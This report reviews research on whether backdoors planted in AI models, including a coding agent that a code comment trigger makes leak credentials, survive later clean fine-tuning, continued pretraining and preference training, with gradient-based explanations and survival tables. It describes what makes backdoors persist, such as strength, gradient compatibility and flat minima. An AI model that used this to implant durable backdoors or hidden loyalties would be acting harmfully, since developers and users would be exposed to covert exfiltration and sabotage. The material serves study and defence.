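# How Well Backdoors in AI Models Survive Further Clean Training

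## Backdoors, clean training and catastrophic forgetting

A backdoor in an AI model is a trained-in behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the model's input. The trigger may be a word, an odd string of characters, a file path, a date or a whole situation. The resulting output or action is called the payload. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, someone who tries the model on everyday tasks will probably notice nothing.

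Companies and users usually train a model further after someone has inserted a backdoor, mostly on data unrelated to the backdoor. This later training is "clean" if its data contains no examples that pair the trigger with the payload and none aimed at the backdoor. A backdoor's persistence is how much of it remains afterwards.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, for example, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built backdoored coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them open files and run commands. The trigger is a comment in program code with the words "TEST MODE" between vertical bars. Computers ignore comments, so it doesn't change how the program runs. But when the agent reads the comment, it issues a command that uploads the .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, to a server the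 attacker controls. Without the comment, the agent carries on with its task.

To implant this behavior, the researchers made 2,345 pairs of training examples from recordings of agents working on software problems. In one example of each pair, they inserted the comment and made the upload command the agent's next action. The other example was the same recording without the comment, followed by the agent's normal next action. Training on both teaches the model to run the payload only when the trigger is present. After 1,000 training updates, the models uploaded the credentials on all 100 test inputs that contained the comment.

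### Who implants a backdoor

The attacker may be an outsider who publishes text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker of this kind, who can contribute at most 0.1 percent of a model's initial training text and knows nothing about the model's design or later training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a similar real case. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, where it gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

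A model supplier has far more power. Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained and released, and the supplier can implant a backdoor, test it and adjust it before release. In the credential example, Zhan and colleagues assume the supplier knows what kind of work the agent will do and what software will surround it, but has none of the customer's training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes the supplier cannot even predict which tasks the customer will train on.

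Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats, along with nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. An employee of an AI laboratory can reach data that outsiders cannot, because developers usually curate the later training data privately. A backdoor could also do more than steal a password. It could give the model a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests.

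Most of these attackers lose control of the model before its training is over. The outsider loses it once the developer has collected the text, and the supplier loses it on release. Whether the insider loses it depends on their access. An employee who could tamper with the last training run, or swap the finished model for another, would have little need for a durable backdoor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) guesses that AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. But an employee who can alter one dataset may have no say over the next, in which case their backdoor, like those of the other attackers, has to survive further training by other people.

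### The training that follows

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them in small steps. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right text, so a model that is certain of the right text has a loss of zero. The gradient has one entry for each weight, and the entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A basic training step moves the weights the opposite way:

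θ′ = θ − ηG

Here θ stands for the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it and G for the gradient. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

In full-weight fine-tuning, a developer updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition is the product of two thin tables. If each is 16 numbers wide, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

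How much further training a backdoor must survive depends on when the attacker inserts it. A backdoor planted through text on the web enters during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and must survive all later training. A backdoor inserted by a model's supplier only has to survive the training the customer adds, but that can be extensive. For example, the software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by taking another company's model, Kimi K2.5, and putting it through continued pretraining, then a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

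Continued pretraining gives the model more training in next-word prediction, on text the developer has chosen for the new purpose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs. Zhan and colleagues trained the credential-leaking agents on 5,000 recordings of an agent solving software tasks, and made 3,000 updates.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which people or another model have judged better. Hu and colleagues trained on 9,369 pairs about safety using direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers often do safety training at this stage, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors.

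Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs, which a reward function scores. The coding agents earned full reward for fixing a software problem, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and none for failing to produce a patch. If no training task contains the trigger, the model rarely produces the backdoor's payload, so the payload rarely receives a bad score.

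Finally, users may fine-tune a released model themselves. Cui and colleagues simulated a user who does this twice. The first round used clean examples of the task in which the attacker had planted the backdoor, which was judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The second used programming and mathematics problems.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The idea that later training could erase earlier learning is much older than language models. It comes from connectionism, a branch of cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple connected units. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) reported that networks rapidly forgot well-learned information as they learned something new. This problem is now called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

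French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 5, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. After five more rounds they were at 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old problems.

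People forget more gradually than these networks do. In experiments from the 1950s, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. McCloskey and Cohen, like Ratcliff, attributed the difference to the networks' design. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. This lets it generalize from old examples to new ones, but learning anything new also changes the weights that the old knowledge depends on.

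Backdoors are also learned, so they should be just as vulnerable to forgetting. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) apply this reasoning to image classifiers in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*. They planted three well-known backdoors that made a network label a dog as a cat, then trained the network on further sets of images. All three attacks had failed after two or three new sets, even though they used a training method designed to reduce forgetting.

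Clean SFT can weaken a backdoor even though clean data never contains the trigger. When Zhan and colleagues put a backdoored agent with 7 billion weights through clean SFT, it went from leaking credentials on all 100 triggered test inputs to leaking them on 20. This is surprising because nothing in clean data directly corrects the backdoor. Imagine two copies of the coding agent, one with the backdoor and one without, that behave identically on every input lacking the comment. Both have exactly the same loss on clean data, so training to lower that loss does not directly push the first copy towards the second.

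The network in the addition experiment also forgot something that its new training didn't contradict. It lost the fact that 1 + 5 is 6, although no sum with a two in it conflicts with that. But the old and new sums looked alike, with the same digits and the same kind of answer, whereas a peculiar comment resembles very little in ordinary code. One might just as well expect the backdoor to survive clean training intact as to be erased by it. The coding agent lost most of its backdoor but kept a fifth of it, which fits neither expectation.

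French's review also warns that forgetting can be incomplete. Early experiments counted a fact as forgotten when the network no longer gave the right answer. Later researchers measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, which implies that much of the old learning was still in the weights, although some forgetting went deeper. A backdoor may likewise leave something in the weights after its payload stops appearing.

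### Measuring what survives

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. The false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it does so. A coding agent that uploaded credentials regardless of what it was reading would have a perfect ASR, but that would be an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. The false triggering rate also matters for persistence, because if the payload appears on ordinary inputs, clean examples of those inputs correct it directly and the puzzle about forgetting does not arise.

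An ASR depends on how the backdoor is tested. The 20 percent above comes from inputs with the comment at a random point in the agent's work. When Zhan and colleagues put the comment at the first possible place, the same agent leaked credentials on 2 inputs in 100. The number of inputs also limits how precise an ASR is. With 100 inputs, the true rate behind a measured 20 percent could easily be 13 or 28 percent, and a measured zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Small differences between two ASRs measured this way may therefore be due to chance.

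Papers also define persistence differently. Zhan and colleagues report the ASR that remains after each stage, while Cui and colleagues report the ASR after later training as a fraction of the ASR at release. The two measures can give quite different impressions, as some of Cui and colleagues' results show. In the table, BadNet plants a backdoor through poisoned training examples, BadEdit plants one by editing the weights directly, and the later training is the round on clean film reviews.

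| Model and method | ASR at release | ASR after clean training | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BadNet | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 100% |

The backdoor in the last row has the highest surviving fraction of the three, but it works only about half the time. The BadNet backdoor in the first row is still more dangerous after losing 30 points. The surviving fraction can also mislead when later training makes the payload easier to produce. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the ASR averaged 30 percent after pretraining and 93 percent at the end of training, a surviving fraction of about 300 percent. The ASR rose because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests when pretraining ended. Readers therefore need the ASR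 from both before and after the later training.

A low ASR can still be dangerous because an attacker may get many attempts. Agents could read a comment in a popular code repository thousands of times. If the comment triggers a backdoor that makes them leak credentials, an ASR of 2 percent would leak about 200 sets in 10,000 readings.

For this reason, Hu and colleagues also report the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produces the payload. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, their largest model produced the payload on 1.8 percent of single tries after all its training, but on 10.5 percent of prompts given 32 tries. With the file path as the trigger, the figures were 50.9 and 92.7 percent.

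If each try had an independent 1.8 percent chance of producing the payload, at least one of 32 tries would succeed about 44 percent of the time, four times the rate Hu and colleagues measured. The likely reason for the gap is that the payload comes up repeatedly on some prompts, and in some of the three models they averaged over, and almost never elsewhere. An attacker who can place the trigger in many different files should therefore do better than one who keeps retrying the same file.

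## Why clean training weakens a behavior whose trigger it never shows

Clean training weakens a backdoor through the weights that the backdoor shares with the new task. An imaginary model with only two weights shows how this can happen. The first weight, b, applies to every input, and the second, t, applies only when the trigger is present. The score for issuing the upload command is therefore b on a clean input and b + t on a triggered one. The model converts this score into a probability, and a score of 0 means 50 percent. If b is −4 and t is 8, the score is −4 on clean inputs and 4 on triggered ones, so the model issues the command on 2 percent of clean inputs and 98 percent of triggered ones.

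Clean examples never end in the upload command, so training on them lowers b. It cannot change t, because t isn't part of a clean input's score. But the triggered score includes b, so it falls too. The command's probability on triggered inputs is 88 percent when b reaches −6 and 50 percent when b reaches −8. The decline slows as b falls, because the gradient on b is proportional to the command's probability on clean inputs, which is only a quarter of one percent when b is −6.

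A real network has billions of weights in place of b. Clean training changes them mostly for reasons unrelated to the payload, such as learning a new tool or a different coding style. Some of these changes strengthen the backdoor and others weaken it, so the overall effect depends on how they add up.

### One clean step

Let L_bd be the backdoor's loss, averaged over triggered inputs with the payload as the right output, and L_cl the loss on clean data. Their gradients at the current weights are G_bd and G_cl. The developer knows nothing of the backdoor and computes only G_cl, so a clean step moves each weight by −η times its entry in G_cl. If the step is small, the resulting change in the backdoor's loss is roughly that distance times the weight's entry in G_bd. Summing over all the weights gives the loss at the new weights, θ′:

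L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Zhan and colleagues use this equation, a first-order Taylor expansion, to analyze their coding agents.

If the inner product is negative, the clean step weakens the backdoor by raising its loss. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the data. In the two-weight model, raising b would increase the clean loss and reduce the backdoor's loss, so the two gradients' entries for b have opposite signs. The clean gradient's entry for t is zero, so only b contributes to the inner product, making it negative.

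The clean and backdoor gradients can agree when the payload relies on something that the clean task also teaches. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the two do not oppose each other in models that match images with captions. Suppose the trigger makes the model treat any picture as a banana. The condition holds if the model represents triggered pictures almost exactly as it represents real bananas, and keeps bananas well apart from everything else. Clean training that preserves the model's ability to recognize bananas then preserves the backdoor too. An attacker can also choose a trigger whose gradient aligns with the clean one, as Cui and colleagues do.

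One would expect an inner product near zero when the trigger has little in common with ordinary data. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this case with the neural tangent kernel, a simplified theory that treats a network as a linear model whose internal features stay fixed during training. In this theory, the change in the model's output on a triggered input is the inner product of that output's gradient and the total movement of the weights. Clean training therefore causes no forgetting if it moves the weights only in directions perpendicular to the backdoor's gradients.

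Zhu and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that backdoor and clean gradients tend to be perpendicular, but they stress that some attacks overlap heavily with the clean task. The theory is also limited because exact formulas for forgetting mostly cover linear and kernel models trained with squared loss, as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. A language model uses a different loss, and its features change as it learns, so gradients that start perpendicular may not stay that way.

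### A thousand steps

Suppose the backdoor's loss is 0.01, which corresponds to a payload probability of about 0.99. Let the learning rate be 0.001 and the inner product −0.5. Each clean step then adds 0.0005 to the loss. If the inner product stayed the same for 1,000 steps, the loss would rise to 0.51 and the probability would fall to about 0.60. At three times the learning rate, the loss would reach 1.51 and the probability would fall to about 0.22.

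The attack success rate (ASR) need not fall at the same pace. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the agent always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). If the whole upload command has a probability of 0.60, every token in it must have a probability of at least 0.60, so the agent would still issue the command every time. If the command's probability is 0.22, the agent might not issue it. The backdoor can therefore weaken considerably while ASR stays at 100 percent, and ASR may then drop suddenly after a long, steady rise in loss.

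In practice, the inner product changes during training, because both gradients depend on the weights, which change at every step. The clean gradient usually shrinks as the model learns the new task. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, the clean training loss fell from about 0.22 in the first 100 updates to below 0.03 in the last 100. Other things being equal, later steps should therefore weaken the backdoor less than earlier ones.

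The backdoor's gradient, by contrast, tends to grow. It is tiny when the model is almost certain of the payload, because the loss is nearly flat there. As the model becomes less certain, the gradient increases, roughly in proportion to the loss while the loss is small, so the erosion speeds up. In the example above, the first step raises the loss by 5 percent, from 0.01 to 0.0105. If that growth compounded, the loss would pass 0.5 after about 80 steps, compared with nearly 1,000 if each step added the same amount.

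Chance also matters. Each of Zhan and colleagues' clean updates used only eight examples, so the clean gradient pointed in a somewhat different direction every time. Their agents' attack success rate went up and down during supervised fine-tuning rather than declining steadily.

The equation also assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same within a step, which is only true of a straight line. Liang and colleagues add a term for the curve. After one clean step, the change in the backdoor's loss is at most

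−η (G_bd · G_cl) + ½ κη²‖G_cl‖²

where κ is a ceiling on how sharply the backdoor's loss curves along the step, and ‖G_cl‖ is the length of the clean gradient. If the length is 1 and κ is 100, the second term is at most 0.00005 in the example, a tenth of the first. Tripling the learning rate triples the first term but multiplies the second by nine, which brings it to almost a third of the first.

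Curvature matters most when the backdoor is well trained, because the model then lies near the bottom of the backdoor's loss, where G_bd is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss can then rise by no more than half the greatest curvature times the square of the distance the weights move. This estimate also relies on an approximation that is good only near the starting weights.

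When the weights are at a minimum of the backdoor's loss, the gradient of that loss is zero and moving in any direction raises it. Once clean training has moved the weights away from the minimum, the gradient is no longer zero, and further steps in the same direction weaken the backdoor. The inner product between the clean task's gradient and the backdoor's gradient, which started at zero, is now negative. This is probably the most general reason why clean training erodes backdoors. It applies even when the new task doesn't conflict with the backdoor, as long as training keeps moving the weights away from where the backdoor worked best.

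How steeply the loss rises around a trained model's weights varies from model to model. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that backdoored models tend to settle in sharper minima than clean ones, which would make an ordinary backdoor fragile. Pham and colleagues train for flat minima to make the backdoor less fragile.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turn the two parts of the first-order equation into measurements that an attacker can make before releasing a model. Strength measures how firmly the model ties the trigger to the payload:

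S = −log(L_bd + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional point of strength means a loss almost three times lower. Compatibility measures how far the clean gradient points along the backdoor's gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

Dividing by the length of G_bd prevents a backdoor from scoring high merely because its gradient is large. A clean training step should lower the backdoor's loss when compatibility is positive and raise it when compatibility is negative.

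For the ordinary backdoors in their three coding agents, all of which started with an ASR of 100 percent, compatibility was negative every time.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion weights | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The model with the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility kept the most of its backdoor behavior. That fits the theory, but comparing three models that also differ in size and design is not enough to separate the effects of the two factors.

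The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by training two LoRA adapters, one to increase strength and one to shift compatibility, and mixing them into the model in different proportions. They measured each variant's strength and compatibility, gave it at least two runs of clean SFT, and compared variants that were nearly equal on one measure but differed on the other.

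Among variants with compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008, the weakest had an ASR of 23 percent after clean SFT, while the strongest kept up to 95 percent. Among variants with strength around 12.9, and also among those around 14.6, ASR generally rose with compatibility, although not at every point.

The trends in this experiment are more informative than the exact percentages, which are specific to its setup. It used an earlier division of the data, in which some recordings were used both to train the LoRA additions and in the developer's SFT. On that division, the unmodified 7-billion-weight agent kept 40 percent of its attacks, not 20. The researchers also measured compatibility on the same data they then used for SFT, and a real attacker would rarely have that data.

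The effect of strength is too large for the first-order equation to explain on its own. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, and a strength of 14 to less than a millionth. If clean training added 0.5 to both losses, the results would be practically indistinguishable. Strength more likely matters because it slows the start of the erosion. A backdoor with a tiny loss also has a tiny gradient, so the first clean steps barely affect it. If each step increases the loss by a fixed percentage, it lowers strength by a fixed amount, so a backdoor that starts at 14 lasts about 40 percent longer than one that starts at 10.

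The strength experiment also shows that compatibility can be a poor predictor of erosion over a long run of clean training. All of its variants had a compatibility close to zero, so the equation predicts almost no erosion from the first clean step. Yet the weakest ended at 23 percent. They probably started much higher, since even the lowest strength in the researchers' full set of variants, 2.25, implies an average payload probability of around 0.9. Either small negative values added up over thousands of steps, or the inner product became more negative as the weights changed.

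Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures describe the model at release, and that gradients and curvature can change over the 3,000 updates that follow. They don't claim to predict the whole course of SFT or the effects of reinforcement learning. They also did not completely separate strength from compatibility, because both depend on the same weights. In addition, the equation describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam. These rescale the step for each weight separately, so the actual step may not point along the clean gradient.

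### A case where forgetting is certain

The first-order equation covers one training step. For whole training runs, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that enough clean training removes a backdoor if the losses have a simple enough shape.

They consider an attacker who poisons a fraction α of the training data once and has no influence afterwards. The poisoned model, θ_mix, minimizes a weighted mixture of the two losses:

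αL_bd + (1 − α)L_cl

The developer then continues training on clean data from the original distribution. Both losses must be strongly convex, meaning each is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards at or above some minimum rate. These minimum rates are σ_bd and σ_cl. The losses must also be smooth, so their gradients cannot change abruptly.

Let θ₀ be the model that minimizes the clean loss alone. The first result limits how far the poisoning can have moved the model from this point:

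‖θ_mix − θ₀‖ ≤ α‖∇L_bd(θ₀)‖ / (ασ_bd + (1 − α)σ_cl)

The numerator contains the gradient of the backdoor's loss at the clean model, which measures how strongly the poisoned examples would push a model that hasn't been trained on them. If the two losses have equal curvature, doubling the fraction of poisoned data doubles the greatest possible distance.

The main theorem shows that clean training by stochastic gradient descent can bring the model as close to θ₀ as desired if the learning rate starts high and shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. The required number of steps grows with α, because a more heavily poisoned model may start farther from θ₀. By a corollary, this schedule returns the model to θ₀ fastest, which suggested to the researchers that high initial learning rates would speed up forgetting.

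The setup also explains why clean and backdoor gradients should oppose each other in the first place. At the lowest point of the mixture, the gradient of the mixture is zero, so

αG_bd = −(1 − α)G_cl

The attacker's training stops where the gradients from the poisoned and clean examples, weighted by their shares of the data, cancel out. The two gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and if a tenth of the data is poisoned, the backdoor's gradient is nine times as long as the clean one. When the developer removes the poisoned examples, nothing cancels the clean gradient, so further training moves the weights away from where the attacker left them.

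This argument holds wherever training on a mixture has converged, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped, and it is consistent with the negative compatibilities in the coding agents. But a large network may fit both kinds of example almost perfectly, in which case both gradients are close to zero and barely change the model. The developer's clean data may also differ from the attacker's.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the clean loss is strongly convex. Such a loss has only one lowest point, and the model at that point has learned nothing from poisoned data, so training that reaches it must remove the backdoor. A neural network can have many settings of its weights with equally low clean loss, some with a backdoor and some without. The two copies of the coding agent that behave identically until they read the comment are an example. Forgetting in real networks is surprising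 because such pairs can exist, and strong convexity rules them out at the minimum.

Li and colleagues' experiments only partly matched their theorem. They planted three kinds of backdoor in networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs. Then they updated each network repeatedly on clean images, which they rotated or recolored a little further each time, and counted how many updates a backdoor survived with an ASR above 50 percent. The backdoors faded, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also implies that more poison should make a backdoor last longer, but this held only up to some fraction of poisoned data. Beyond that, backdoors survived fewer updates, and eventually none for all three attacks. The researchers concluded that the relationship between poison and survival is more complex in deep networks than in their theory.

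If a network has many clean minima, clean training may stop at one that still contains the backdoor. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in networks that classify items by their links to other items, backdoors whose gradients were compatible with the clean task survived long series of clean updates.

### The shape of the clean loss

Pham and colleagues looked at what lies between a backdoored model and its fine-tuned version. They trained image classifiers on photographs and on traffic signs, with a small colored square in the corner of the picture as the trigger. Then they fine-tuned each classifier on a small set of clean images it had not seen. This gave them two settings of the same weights, θ_B before fine-tuning and θ_F after it. They also built intermediate models along the straight line between the two:

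θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_B + sθ_F

The model is the backdoored one at s = 0 and the fine-tuned one at s = 1. At s = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in those two models. The researchers tested the models along this range on clean and triggered images.

Along the line from θ_B to θ_F, the loss on triggered images gradually rose and the ASR fell almost to zero, while the loss and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Models with and without the backdoor are therefore connected by a path along which the clean loss is nearly constant. A developer can move the model out of the region where the backdoor works while barely affecting its clean performance.

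But a flat loss does little to push the weights in any direction, so why does fine-tuning move them out of the region where the backdoor works? The straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning may be misleading, since training need not have followed it. The developer's examples are also a new and limited sample, and the loss on them need not be flat where the average loss over all clean images is. Even where the loss is flat, the weights drift somewhat because each step uses only a few examples. If the backdoor works only in a small part of the low-loss region, this drift is more likely to take a model out of that part than to keep it there.

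Weight decay is too weak to explain why a coding agent lost four fifths of its successful attacks. This common training setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the data make use of it, so it would shrink even a weight like t that serves only the trigger. But with the weight decay that Zhan and colleagues used to implant the backdoor, and the learning rate of their clean SFT, 3,000 steps would shrink a weight by only about 0.15 percent.

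*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and backdoor losses while fine-tuning models with four different backdoors. Even when ordinary fine-tuning used all the available clean data, the backdoor loss often stayed low. The paper attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning minimizing only the clean loss.

The two findings are compatible if the valley floor is level, because the outcome then depends on how far and in which direction training moves the weights. Pham and colleagues' own traffic-sign classifier showed both outcomes, with an ASR after fine-tuning of 3 percent at one learning rate and 93 percent at half that rate. Its accuracy on clean images was about 97 percent in both cases, so a developer who checked only that could not have told the two models apart.

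## How quickly backdoors fade under ordinary supervised training

Ordinary backdoors, which aren't designed to last, usually weaken under clean supervised training, but at very different speeds. Some vanished in a single round of fine-tuning, while others still worked every time after thousands of clean examples. The later training varies as much as the backdoors do, so a survival figure means little without details of that training.

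### Image classifiers

Researchers first measured this fading in image classifiers. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found fine-tuning unreliable for removing backdoors but considered only models that stay the same after release. Li and colleagues kept updating their models on clean images, rotating or recoloring the images a little more each time. Their backdoors started with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99 percent.

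The attack success rate of all three attacks fell gradually over successive updates, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. Larger rotations and color shifts made the backdoors fade faster, presumably because the network had to change more to adapt to them.

Guo and colleagues found that their three attacks failed after the network was trained on two or three new sets of images. They also made heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. At first the trigger had the most influence, and the network labeled a dog as a cat. After more training, the dog's face had more influence than the trigger, and the network labeled the dog correctly again.

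Neither result gives a rate that applies to language models. The networks tested are far smaller, and an "update" in Li and colleagues' experiments is a round of training on new images rather than a single training step.

### Continued pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how well a backdoor survives continued pretraining. They used the open model Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved copies from many points in its training. This let the researchers resume pretraining from the halfway point under nearly the original conditions. They mixed in passages with three Latin-sounding words inserted at a random point, after which the text switched from English to German for 300 tokens. The model learned to switch to German after reading those words.

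Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100 percent, Souly and colleagues stopped adding poisoned passages and trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, during which the ASR fell only slowly. Each step covered 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the clean training came to about 3.6 billion tokens, a little over 1 percent of Pythia's full pretraining.

The researchers ran this test on three backdoors, each implanted with a different mixture of poisoned and clean text. The mixtures differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and in how many of its passages contained the trigger. All three backdoors started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100 percent but faded at different rates. One lost more than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so stopping the test early would have made the wrong one look more durable. With only three mixtures to compare,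 the researchers drew no conclusion about what kind of poisoning makes a backdoor last.

In another test, they took a copy of Pythia saved 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, trained it on five batches containing only poisoned passages, and then finished the original schedule on clean text. The ASR fell more and more slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the drop between steps 10 and 100 is as large as the drop between steps 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest in this final stretch, which probably helped the backdoor survive.

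Clean training also made this backdoor harder to notice. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when it read words that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, while the ASR on the real trigger declined much more slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives attackers a reason to poison data early in a training run.

The main experiments in the same paper also imply that pretraining erases backdoors slowly. The researchers trained models from scratch on text with 250 poisoned documents scattered randomly through it, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model had 13 billion weights and read 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average. It still learned the backdoor, which would have been very unlikely if the clean text between two poisoned documents had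 erased what the model learned from the first. Halving or doubling the usual amount of clean text for the two smallest models made little difference.

### Fine-tuning a chat model

Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor much more thoroughly. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests that ended in the trigger and to refuse the same kind of request without it. In one version, they put all of these examples first and followed them with harmless questions and answers. After 100,000 harmless examples, or about 3,100 updates, the attack success rate was close to zero, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

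The same amount of clean data had almost no effect when the researchers shuffled the poisoned examples into it. The ASR then depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The two findings are compatible because a model trained on shuffled data keeps seeing poisoned examples throughout training. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, then on average they are about 1,000 examples apart and only about 1,000 clean examples follow the last one. The shuffled experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a backdoor fades after poisoning stops.

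In shorter runs, with 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total, poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the end of training. Yet 20 poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came before the harmless examples, and failed to implant one when they came after. Souly and colleagues infer that harmless fine-tuning made the payload harder to learn without completely removing it from a model that had already learned it, but they have no good explanation for this. The number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how much clean training it takes to remove one.

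### Coding agents

Clean fine-tuning also removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, but the attack success rate was still 7 to 20 percent after 3,000 updates. At eight recordings per update, the agents went through the developer's 5,000 recordings almost five times. The learning rate was equal to the peak rate the researchers had used to implant the backdoor.

To find out whether more training would remove the rest of the backdoor, the researchers gave the 7-billion-weight agent another 3,100 updates on the same recordings. The ASR fell from 20 to 17 percent, but with 100 test inputs, that change could easily be due to chance. They then continued training from almost the same point in two separate runs. The ASR was 16 percent after 800 more updates on the old recordings, and 2 percent after 3,100 updates on 4,871 recordings that the agent had never seen.

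By the time of this split, the agent had been through the original recordings nearly ten times. It probably fitted them so well that the clean gradient was small, and a small gradient barely changes any weights, including those that hold a backdoor. Unfamiliar recordings would make the gradient larger again. But the new recordings also showed failed attempts at software tasks, while the originals showed successful ones, and training on the new recordings ran almost four times as long. Zhan and colleagues therefore do not attribute the drop to new data alone. They also did not establish whether the agent still did its job as well afterwards.

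The results also depended heavily on how the researchers split the recordings between implanting the backdoor, testing it and fine-tuning the agent. The table compares the final split with the earlier one, used in their experiment on strength and compatibility. The training procedure was the same for both.

| Agent and position of the trigger | ASR after clean training, earlier split | ASR after clean training, final split |
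|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, random position | 49% | 8% |
| 7 billion weights, random position | 40% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights, first possible position | 51% | 2% |

In the earlier split, some software tasks could appear in more than one part of the data, which may have helped the backdoor survive. Direct copying cannot explain much of the gap, because the backdoor and clean training sets shared only two recordings. The earlier version also used slightly more examples with the trigger to implant the backdoor, 2,500 instead of 2,345. Whatever the cause, this seemingly minor change in the data shifted the 3-billion-weight agent's ASR by 41 points.

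### Film reviews, then other tasks

Cui and colleagues compared how well backdoors implanted by three ordinary methods survived their two rounds of clean training. In BadNet, the attacker adds a few rare tokens to film reviews and trains the model to answer those reviews with "sorry, I cannot answer that." BadNet-CE does the same, but the attacker first searches for trigger tokens that maximize the probability of this answer. BadEdit edits the weights directly and needs only 15 prompts. The table gives the ASR at each stage.

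| Model | Method | At release | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100% | 70% | below 30% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
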